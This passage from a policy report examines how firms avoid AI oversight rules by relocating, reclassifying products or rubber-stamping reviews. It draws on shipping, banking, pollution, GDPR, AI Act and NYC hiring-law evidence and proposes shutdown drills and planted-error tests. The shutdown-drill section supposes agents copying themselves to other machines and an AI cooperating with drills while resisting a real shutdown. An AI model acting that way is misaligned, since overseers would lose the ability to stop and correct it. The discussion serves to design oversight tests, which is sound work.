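A 30% share would not have been enough if owners could easily have offered a different product in each market. In the earlier example of two AI firms, a firm still gains 15.4 by dropping oversight elsewhere when a rule covers 30% of sales. But a shipowner can't switch a tanker between single and double hulls for each voyage. A tanker lasts 20 years or more and may work for many customers, so a new single-hull ship would have lost access to the American market for most of its life.

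The review estimated that a double-hull tanker cost 9–17% more to build and 5–13% more to operate and maintain. Replacing the world's single-hull fleet and running the new ships for 20 years would cost an extra $30 billion, or about 10 cents per barrel of oil. The increase equaled a tenth of the cost of transport, a heavy burden for owners whose profits were already low. But transport made up only 5–10% of the delivered price of oil, so buyers would pay at most 1% more. Owners could eventually pass the cost on because their competitors faced the same requirement.

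Some companies, including Shell, Elf and Denmark's A.P. Moller, stopped serving American ports, Oil & Gas Journal's *Solons reject tanker accord boycott grows* reported in July 1990. They objected to unlimited liability for oil spills, and Congress had not yet decided whether to require double hulls. Shell later planned to cut its fleet from 90 tankers to 50 after a review prompted by the liability law, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell Slates Reduction in Tanker Fleet* (1991).

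Other ships took over the business, and seaborne oil imports rose by 19% between 1990 and 1994. The National Research Council could not clearly attribute any change in trading patterns to the law. This is weak evidence about double hulls, because the law did not force any single-hull ships out until 1995, but it is better evidence that the boycott over liability failed to cut off American buyers.

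The law also had an exemption that let single-hull tankers keep unloading offshore until 2015. The largest tankers could not enter the shallow ports on the Gulf of Mexico when fully loaded, so they unloaded at a deepwater port 18 miles off Louisiana or transferred their oil to smaller ships at sea. About 30% of imported crude arrived by these routes. The National Research Council found that this exemption, together with an IMO rule that let older tankers keep sailing if they carried less oil, "virtually nullified" the American age limit for large ships.

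The American law alone would also have let owners send their old ships elsewhere. The National Research Council notes that it only barred them from American trade, while the IMO rule forced them to retire. Later accidents increased the pressure. After the tanker Prestige broke up in November 2002, Spain and France took their own action against single-hull tankers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 108-842*. The American phase-out ended on 1 January 2015 (Helton 2014, *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers*).

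Double hulls seem to have reduced pollution. In US Coast Guard data for 2001 to 2008, they reduced the average spill size by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in tank-barge accidents. But some early designs met the rule without giving the expected protection. Ships with a single cargo tank across their full width had about twice the projected oil loss of those with divided tanks, and four of the 19 double-hull designs the review analysed could become unstable during loading or unloading.

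### Banks that lend where rules are lighter

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose shareholders expect a 10% return and depositors accept 3%. If a regulator raises the requirement from $8 to $10 for every $100 of loans, the bank replaces $2 of deposits with more expensive capital and pays an extra 14 cents a year per $100 of loans. If the loans earn 5% interest, that is about 3% of the bank's revenue from them.

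A bank can avoid some national rules without moving its headquarters by operating abroad through a subsidiary instead of a branch. According to *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under the host country's rules, while a foreign branch remains subject to the home country's rules.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) studied the loans and other investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. These holdings grew by an average of 2.9% a year. Other things equal, they grew 2.6 percentage points faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the one with the most. Banks from stricter countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in laxer ones.

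Light regulation was not enough to attract banks, though, since a bank gains little from it if it can't get its money back. A one-standard-deviation increase in a country's legal protection for lenders raised growth by 6 points, more than twice the effect of going from the most to the least restrictive country. Regulation also had a stronger effect where property rights were secure.

The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because governments may change their rules in response to money flowing in or out. To address this, Houston and colleagues compared changes in regulation with later changes in lending and used several other statistical methods. Their results held, but they acknowledge that such problems are hard to eliminate.

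Banks may take more risks abroad even if they lend the same amount there. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) examined 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Most of the banks were foreign-owned, which allowed comparisons between, for example, Czech towns dominated by an Austrian bank and those dominated by a Belgian one. Tighter restrictions on banks' activities at home were associated with lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home were too, but less strongly. Both associations were stronger where supervision at home was less efficient.

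The published study also linked lower barriers to opening a bank at home with lower standards abroad, which fits less well with the idea that strict rules export risk. An earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking Abroad* (2011), used 13 countries and a different measure of regulation, and associated lax home rules, not strict ones, with riskier lending abroad. The published study is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

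Karolyi, who studied cross-border bank takeovers with Alvaro Taboada, concludes that not all regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern. Rules that target foreign lending can also reduce it instead of diverting it. In *Post-crisis International Banking*, Ichiue and Lambert (2016) found that tighter rules on banks' international operations could explain about half of the fall in foreign lending relative to GDP after 2007.

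Regulators have tried to limit arbitrage through the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. In 1988 it agreed on minimum capital of 8% of a bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk. The minimum applies to a whole banking group, so a bank can't escape it by lending through a foreign subsidiary. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the committee has also required members to apply one another's extra capital requirements during lending booms, which works like a destination rule. If Sweden raises its requirement on loans to Swedish borrowers, other members must apply the increase to their own banks' loans there, up to an agreed limit.

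The Basel Committee can't make law, and *Uneven Regulatory Playing Field* finds that bank rules remain mostly national and vary widely. Governments also watch what their competitors do. In 2025 Britain postponed most of its latest Basel rules to January 2027, and the EU postponed its rules on trading risk to the same date, both citing uncertainty about American plans.

### Factories and pollution havens

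According to the pollution haven hypothesis, polluting industries move to countries with weak environmental rules, especially as trade becomes cheaper. Early studies that compared pollution costs with trade across industries found little sign of this. Ederington and Levinson, working with Jenny Minier, found that this was partly because pollution control made up a small part of most industries' costs and the industries with the highest pollution control costs were the least able to move. A cement works, for instance, needs to be near its customers because cement is expensive to transport.

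Most trade also takes place among rich countries with fairly similar rules, which hides any effect on trade with poorer ones. After allowing for these differences, the researchers found that pollution costs significantly increased imports from developing countries and in polluting industries that could move easily.

Levinson and Taylor (2008) explain in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* that the early methods were also biased. A region with good ports and cheap energy may attract many factories and then adopt strict rules because of their smoke. A simple comparison of regions would then make strict rules seem good for industry.

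Industry averages can also hide a rule's effect on imports. Suppose an industry makes equal amounts of two products, with pollution costs of 1% and 5%, so its average cost is 3%. If a new rule raises the higher cost to 8% and all production of that product moves abroad, the industry's average falls to 1%. The rule has increased imports, but the data show imports rising as average pollution costs fall.

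To avoid these problems, Levinson and Taylor followed 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 and predicted how strict each industry's rules would be from conditions in the states where it was concentrated. Net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most. For the average industry, the effect of regulation equalled about 10% of the total increase in trade. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that it was more than half for the 20 industries with the heaviest burden.

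*Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies, including theirs, and all four found that stricter American policy increased net imports. The evidence that companies built factories abroad to escape the rules is weaker, and the same review cites a 2003 study that found little evidence of this. Imports can rise without any factory moving if foreign competitors sell more.

For most manufacturers, other costs matter much more than pollution controls. American factories spent about $21 billion running their pollution controls in 2005, less than 1% of the value of their output. A company that saves 1% by moving abroad but pays 3% more for transport is better off staying. Governments can also take away the advantage of moving. Since January 2026, EU importers of steel, cement and some other goods have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them.

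### How AI compares

| Rule | What can move | Where it binds | Cost relative to revenue | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-state ship rules | Registration, without moving the ship | Origin | No clear estimate; owners also save on taxes and wages | Varies by flag | 55% of tonnage under the ten largest open registries |
| Port inspections | Ships that don't need the port | Destination | Repairs and delays, mainly for bad ships | Detention and bans | Fewer losses; a shadow fleet remains |
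| US double hulls | Old tankers, but not American demand for oil | Destination | About 10% of transport costs; at most 1% of the oil price | Exclusion from US waters | Near-worldwide adoption, with an offshore loophole |
| National bank rules | Lending and subsidiaries | Origin for branches, host country for subsidiaries | About 3% in the example | National supervisors, with common Basel standards | Faster growth of lending where rules were lighter |
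| US pollution rules | Production, often at high cost | Origin | Under 1% for manufacturers overall | National and state regulators | More imports, mainly in the most affected industries |

An AI developer that runs its models abroad can keep serving the same customers, just as a Liberian-flagged ship can keep visiting Rotterdam. But a port inspector can board the ship, check its hull for cracks and stop it from leaving. A regulator can't detain a model on a foreign server, and may need the provider's cooperation to find out whether anyone really supervises it. Copies of an open-weight model can spread without passing any checkpoint where a regulator could inspect or stop them.

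The double-hull rule for oil tankers is a better model for features that developers build into AI during training than for requests for human approval, which are easy to vary by market. American oil importers also had no easy alternative to tankers, whereas a customer who dislikes a supervised AI agent may be able to download an unsupervised one.

Large AI companies, like international banks, operate through subsidiaries in many countries, so regulators could apply an oversight duty to the whole group. This duty would be harder to enforce than a capital requirement. Banks depend on licences, deposit insurance and access to central banks, which gives regulators power over banks that they lack over most AI developers. Regulators can also check a bank's capital against its accounts, but there is no comparable measure of how well people supervise an AI system.

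The pollution studies suggest that a rule that is cheap to follow would drive away little business. But computing work is much easier to move than a factory, so a cost too small to make a steelmaker relocate its plant could still lead an AI company to run its tests in another country.

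## Do firms avoid the duty by changing the product?

Some firms do change a product, or just its description, to stay outside a rule. Nobody knows how many, because a firm that considers itself exempt usually has nothing to report. Either change can be much cheaper than moving abroad. Uber argued that its test cars were not autonomous before it moved them to Arizona. Whether a rule covers an AI product may depend on how much a person contributes to a decision, what the firm says the product is for, or how the firm releases it.

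### Is a score a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 applies if software rejects a loan application by itself, but it may not apply if an employee makes the final decision based on the software's recommendation.

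SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on a similar distinction when it said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which would not tell her how it had weighed the data behind her score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

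The judges wanted to prevent companies from circumventing Article 22. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Two companies could then remove an applicant's protection by dividing one automated decision between them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

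After the ruling, a credit agency can no longer escape Article 22 merely because a lender issues the refusal. Whether the article applies to the agency depends on how much the score influences the lender, but the lender holds most of the evidence about that. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not normally decisive on its own. A lender whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence may still be outside Article 22.

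Courts can check such claims. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam examined how Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed these cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar boundary. Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category, and therefore from the oversight duties, even if they serve a sensitive purpose such as hiring. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a system qualifies if its provider intends it to do any of the following:

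- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment.

According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the last condition covers indexing, searching and translating documents. Software that translates job applications would probably qualify. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, finances or reliability. Most tools that score applicants or borrowers therefore cannot use these conditions to avoid high-risk status. Software that ranks the translated applications, for example, would be high-risk even if a recruiter read every one.

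A provider might instead split its product into a translator, a summariser and a comparison tool, and claim an exemption for each. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the exemption does not apply if a system is part of a larger one, such as an AI agent, whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. The CJEU earlier applied much the same reasoning to SCHUFA and the banks.

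Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, so the public needs some way to see who has claimed one. The Commission originally proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems in an EU database. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that European data protection authorities objected, arguing that the change would undermine accountability and public trust.

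The European Union kept the registration duty in its July 2026 amendments but removed two items from the form. Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* identifies them as a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and a list of the member states where it is available. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, write down their assessment before selling the system and show it to national authorities on request. Outsiders will be able to count the providers that claim their systems do only preparatory work, but not check their reasons. The high-risk category doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to know how many providers will make that claim.

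### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Whether the law applies depends on how much a person contributes to the decision, although it does not mandate human oversight. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software but only one would need an audit, if they rely on its output to different degrees.

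In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided that their recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Others may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about low-paid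 work.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. These statements are consistent with reclassification, but they don't establish that anyone changed a product or a hiring process to escape the law.

Apart from the price of an audit, employers had another reason to avoid the law, which was that publishing the results could help someone sue them. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a hiring process looks suspicious if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If 50% of men and 35% of women advance, for example, the ratio is 0.7. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then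 not published it. A duty to supervise an AI system would not necessarily produce such damaging evidence, so firms might have less reason to avoid it.

Publication became somewhat more common. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. They searched for every report they could find instead of sampling employers, so their total isn't directly comparable to the earlier 18.

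The New York State Comptroller then examined how well the city had enforced the law until June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also tested the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

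Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies in the city's review had already published audits, so the review missed the employers that had decided they were exempt. Wright and colleagues had believed that the city lacked the power to investigate without a complaint, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The city accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but declined to look for violations proactively, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence would be hard to find, because the city mostly waits for complaints and applicants seldom know which software rejected them.

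### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before a company can sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, must not analyse images or signals such as heart rhythms, and must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

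A program that reads a patient's records and suggests three antibiotics, with the test results and guidelines that support each, can be exempt because a doctor can check its reasoning. In contrast, the FDA required evidence before it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. This system detects an eye disease caused by diabetes from photographs of the retina, without a specialist to interpret them. In a trial with 900 patients, it identified about 87% of those with more than a mild form of the disease. The doctor's role isn't the only difference, because software that analyses medical images is a device even if a doctor checks every result.

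Whether software is regulated as a medical device can depend on small details of its design. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, while software that gave a list of options could be exempt. A company could therefore try to avoid review by displaying three answers instead of one. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

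The 2022 guidance also treated software that warns of an emergency as a device, because a doctor may not have time to check its reasoning. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was one of its examples. By then hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis warning system that the FDA had not authorised. It came from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital found that the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the analysis.

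Doctors could ignore Epic's warnings but could not examine the proprietary model that produced them. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis test from another company, Prenosis, which had paid for a review, unlike Epic. It isn't clear that Epic designed its product to avoid FDA review, since it introduced the product years before the agency clarified its position.

### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Nobody may offer or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but not for therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

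Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy chatbot called Ash, responded by blocking users in Illinois. The Associated Press reported that another company, Earkick, kept its chatbot available but changed the description on its website from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". This is one of the clearest examples of reclassification. The Illinois law may not have been the only reason, as the FDA was also beginning to examine AI mental health products at the time.

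Not every withdrawal was a response to the ban. Woebot Health closed its therapy chatbot at the end of June 2025, a month before the governor signed the law. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation.

People in Illinois could still discuss their problems with ChatGPT and other general chatbots, whose developers did not market them as therapy. Slingshot complained to its users that the law banned products like Ash but left general chatbots alone. The company had an obvious commercial interest, but it was right about the gap. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and its academic partners classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is nearly 50 million a day, though few of them may resemble therapy.

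There seem to be no published figures on how many of Ash's users switched to a general chatbot. If many did, the law may have moved them to a less suitable product. Specialised chatbots can also have more human supervision. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Participants with depression reported a 51% average reduction in symptoms, but the trial compared them with people on a waiting list, so it does not show that Therabot works better than ChatGPT or a therapist.

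Whether the AI Act classifies a product as high-risk also depends on its stated purpose, but a disclaimer alone is not enough to avoid that classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take into account everything a provider publishes about its product, including advertisements and examples. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot counts as high-risk. A company that advertises its chatbot by showing it ranking job applicants can't avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding recruitment in the terms of service.

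A company that consistently excludes recruitment from a general chatbot's permitted uses can still sell it outside the high-risk category. If an employer then adapts the chatbot to screen applicants, the employer may take on the provider's duties. The duty would then still apply, but to a business that may know much less about how the system works. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

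### Publishing the model or keeping it in-house

A shutdown duty on hosted models could favour open-weight models. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company that receives an emergency order to notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order, which the government would then verify. A developer cannot carry out or confirm such an order for copies on other people's computers. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 reflected this limit by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled.

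The duty may affect customers more than developers. Suppose a bank would lose $50 million for each day without its AI system, and it estimates a 1% chance each year that the government will shut down its supplier for five days. The expected loss is $2.5 million a year, so the bank would pay up to that much extra to run its own copy of an equally good open-weight model. A developer of hosted models could lose this customer even if its shutdown mechanism cost almost nothing to build, and the bank would then avoid justified shutdowns as well as mistaken ones.

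No developer is known to have published a model's weights to avoid a shutdown duty. This is weak evidence that none would, since no such duty is in force for general AI models. Developers also have other reasons to publish weights. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company wanted to avoid depending on competitors' technology and did not make its money by selling access to models. If Meta had published the same model under a shutdown duty, an outsider could easily have mistaken this commercial strategy for avoidance.

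There is a little more evidence about how companies label their models. The AI Act excuses providers of open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risks. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse argued in 2024 that this gives companies a reason to call their models open while withholding important information, such as the training data. They found that many supposedly open models shared little beyond their weights, but they did not show that companies chose the label because of the Act.

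A developer could also avoid the duty by using a model only inside the company. Nobody outside could switch the model off, and the American bill would not require that anyone be able to. The developer would give up sales, so this makes sense only if the model is worth more for internal research or programming than as a product. Labs already use new models internally before release, for testing and for their own work. A shutdown duty that began at release would give them a small additional reason to wait, but no company has publicly given this as its reason.

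Publishing a model's weights differs from the other ways of avoiding a duty because it cannot be undone. Illinois could extend its law to Earkick's "self care" chatbot next year, and Earkick would have to comply. But a developer could not comply with a shutdown duty if lawmakers extended it to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### When the boundary rewards human control

A firm that leaves a rule's scope has not necessarily evaded the rule. Congress exempted medical software that doctors can check because it wanted to encourage such software, and Illinois allowed AI that works under a therapist. Wright and colleagues want New York's law to cover hiring tools regardless of how employers use them, but they concede that its current scope may lead employers to rely less on algorithms. One company in their survey had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still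 used them elsewhere. If its recruiters now read those applications themselves, the law has increased human control even without an audit.

A boundary can also reward the appearance of human control. Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications a year and an audit would cost $50,000. If recruiters earning $30 an hour spend five minutes on each application, the review costs $250,000. If they spend five seconds clicking "approve", it costs about $4,200. An employer that only wants to save money will choose the five-second review if it expects the city to accept it as human judgement. If not, it will pay for the audit, which costs less than real review. The boundary therefore encourages real review only among employers that want it for other reasons or expect an inspector to notice the difference.

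The argument that boundaries work as intended is most convincing for medical software, because an inspector can open the program and see whether it explains its recommendations. Doctors may still accept bad advice without reading the explanation, but the company has to provide one. In hiring, the exemption depends on how each employer's recruiters work, which New York's inspectors have seldom examined.

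## Does a uniform rule produce real oversight or only paperwork?

An oversight mandate may produce little more than paperwork if inspectors can't tell attentive supervisors from people who just click "approve". Suppose real oversight costs a firm 10 and rubber-stamping costs 1. If both satisfy the law, the careful firm pays 9 more than a rival that rubber-stamps.

In the earlier example of two firms, a firm gained 22 by dropping oversight: 20 in extra sales and 10 in saved costs, minus 8 in harm from accidents. With rubber-stamp oversight, a firm's agent is almost as fast, so the firm gains 20 + 9 − 8 = 21. The law therefore reduces the gain from avoiding real oversight by only 1. Both firms choose the rubber stamp and earn 33 each, less than the 34 they earned without a law and the 40 they would earn with real oversight. Higher fines don't help, because both firms pass inspection.

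### What compliance costs

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of human oversight separately from that of the other planned duties. Using a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000, they listed the tasks each duty would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and multiplied the time by €32 an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff and purchases.

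Human oversight cost €7,764 a year, made up of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software and €864 for 27 hours of other staff time, including training. The study's other four duties covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, and accuracy and robustness. All five together cost €29,277 a year, about 17% of the system's value.

The oversight figure is especially uncertain because the researchers didn't know what kind of supervision the law would accept or whether firms would have to redesign their systems. Most experts at their workshop also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

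The estimate also doesn't rise with the number of decisions. A tenth of a full-time job is about 190 hours a year. If the system screens 100,000 job applications, that leaves about seven seconds for each. The money could pay for someone to monitor the system's general performance, but not for a careful review of every applicant.

The Act's total cost became a political dispute. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presented a report by the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The report also put the cost for a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

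*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, objected that the €31 billion figure seemed to apply the 17% to all AI investment. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's highest forecasts of EU investment for 2021 to 2025 total €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and many firms already did some of the required work. With both adjustments, the study's figures for the same five years total €1.0 billion to €2.4 billion, before the cost of certification.

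The €400,000 was probably the sum of up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS replied that only a company without such a system would pay the full amount. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff considered it "misleading" to count this cost, because most companies that make AI already have one. Mueller said the dispute depended on what share of AI the law would classify as high-risk.

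The European Commission acknowledged in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that no reliable calculations of the AI Act's costs to businesses existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

Industry estimates are much higher than the 2021 study's cost per system. *Making digital regulation work* describes a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 AI providers, that put the cost for small and medium-sized companies at €200,000 a year or more. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) estimates that a company with 50 workers would spend €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year. She heads DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby group, and her initial range isn't independent evidence. The lower figure comes from the 2021 study. She cites the German AI Association for the upper one, which seems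 to include €300,000 in annual running costs.

Neither industry estimate includes a separate figure for human oversight. Much of the money would pay for certification, documentation and management systems, which a firm needs whether or not its supervisors are attentive. A company could therefore spend hundreds of thousands of euros on compliance and still save 9 by letting its supervisors rubber-stamp decisions.

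### Can people do what the law asks?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. He found that they assumed people could supervise algorithms effectively, although evidence suggested that people could not reliably do this. He argued that the policies could even cause harm, because officials may adopt a faulty algorithm more readily if a person is nominally in charge of it. He proposed requiring agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. Spatola (2026) writes that keeping a "human in the loop" is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

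A later experiment tested how well professionals correct a biased system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They trained two AI systems on data from about 500 people who had completed an effort task and a trust game in a laboratory. They designed one to be fair with respect to gender and nationality. The other, designed only to be accurate, favoured men and Germans.

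The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, some with AI recommendations and some without. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and its advice shifted their choices against women and Italians. Their choices were less gender-biased with the fair system but still reflected their own prejudices. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

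The professionals were not necessarily careless, since a preference for men becomes visible over many decisions, while each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. In interviews, participants also said they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Better instructions and regular statistics on outcomes might therefore help more than telling reviewers to concentrate.

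A 2025 American experiment found a similar effect. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates with or without simulated AI advice. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

Experienced supervisors tend to catch more of an AI's errors. In a German study from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%. Hiring experts therefore improves oversight, which is one reason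 better oversight costs more, but even they misclassified most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. In her metaphor, the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

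Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the death of Elaine Herzberg. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The metaphor fits only partly, because although Uber's decisions contributed to the crash, Vasquez could probably have reacted in time if she had not been looking at her phone.

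Green describes a similar shift of blame in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had checked too little, but blaming them drew attention away from the department's decision to use the software.

A firm that can shift blame this way has another reason to prefer nominal oversight. In the example, each firm without real oversight bears 8 in harm from its own accidents. If blaming a supervisor spares the firm 3 of that, it gains 20 + 9 − 5 = 24 with nominal oversight. It would gain only 22 with no oversight at all, so it would hire a nominal supervisor even if no law required one.

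A company can shift only some of the blame to a human supervisor. Employers usually remain liable in civil law for what their staff do at work, and regulators fined Citigroup even though one of its traders had entered the mistaken order. A supervisor is more likely to protect a company from criminal charges and bad publicity. Htin wants courts to go further and treat a company as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. Under that rule, a supervisor who merely approves whatever the system produces would increase the company's liability.

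### How to test a shutdown mechanism

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just the presence of a reviewer. An inspector could verify this for a shutdown mechanism by running a drill.

An inspector would arrive unannounced, ask whoever is on duty to stop a particular service, and time how long it takes. The inspector would then use an outside account to check whether the service still answers requests, and search the logs for agents that are still running, including any copies they have started on other machines. A company that claims it can stop 2,000 agents within five minutes would fail if a dozen were still placing orders in the sixth.

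Stopping a live service can harm customers, so an inspector running a shutdown drill might stop only a small part of the service or choose a quiet hour. A limited drill could miss faults that appear only at full scale. Repeating the drill when the usual engineer is away would show whether anyone else knows the procedure. Knight Capital would probably have failed such a drill, since it had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system.

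A shutdown drill tests whether the switch works, but not whether staff judge well when to use it. OpenAI's staff saw a warning weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but they decided not to stop the test. An inspector could test that judgement by sending staff on duty realistic alerts from a staged incident, without telling them which alerts are real. Even then, an AI system that recognises a drill might cooperate with it but resist a real shutdown.

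### How to test the supervisors

Proving that a supervisor relied too much on an AI is difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been. Planted errors avoid this problem because the inspector knows the right answer in advance. The test would work like this:

1. Experts prepare cases in which the AI's recommendation is clearly wrong, along with some in which it is clearly right.
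2. The inspector mixes them into the reviewers' normal work over several months, without saying which they are.
3. Software records each reviewer's answer and removes the planted case before it can affect a real person.
4. The inspector calculates how many errors the reviewers caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected. Without the second figure, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

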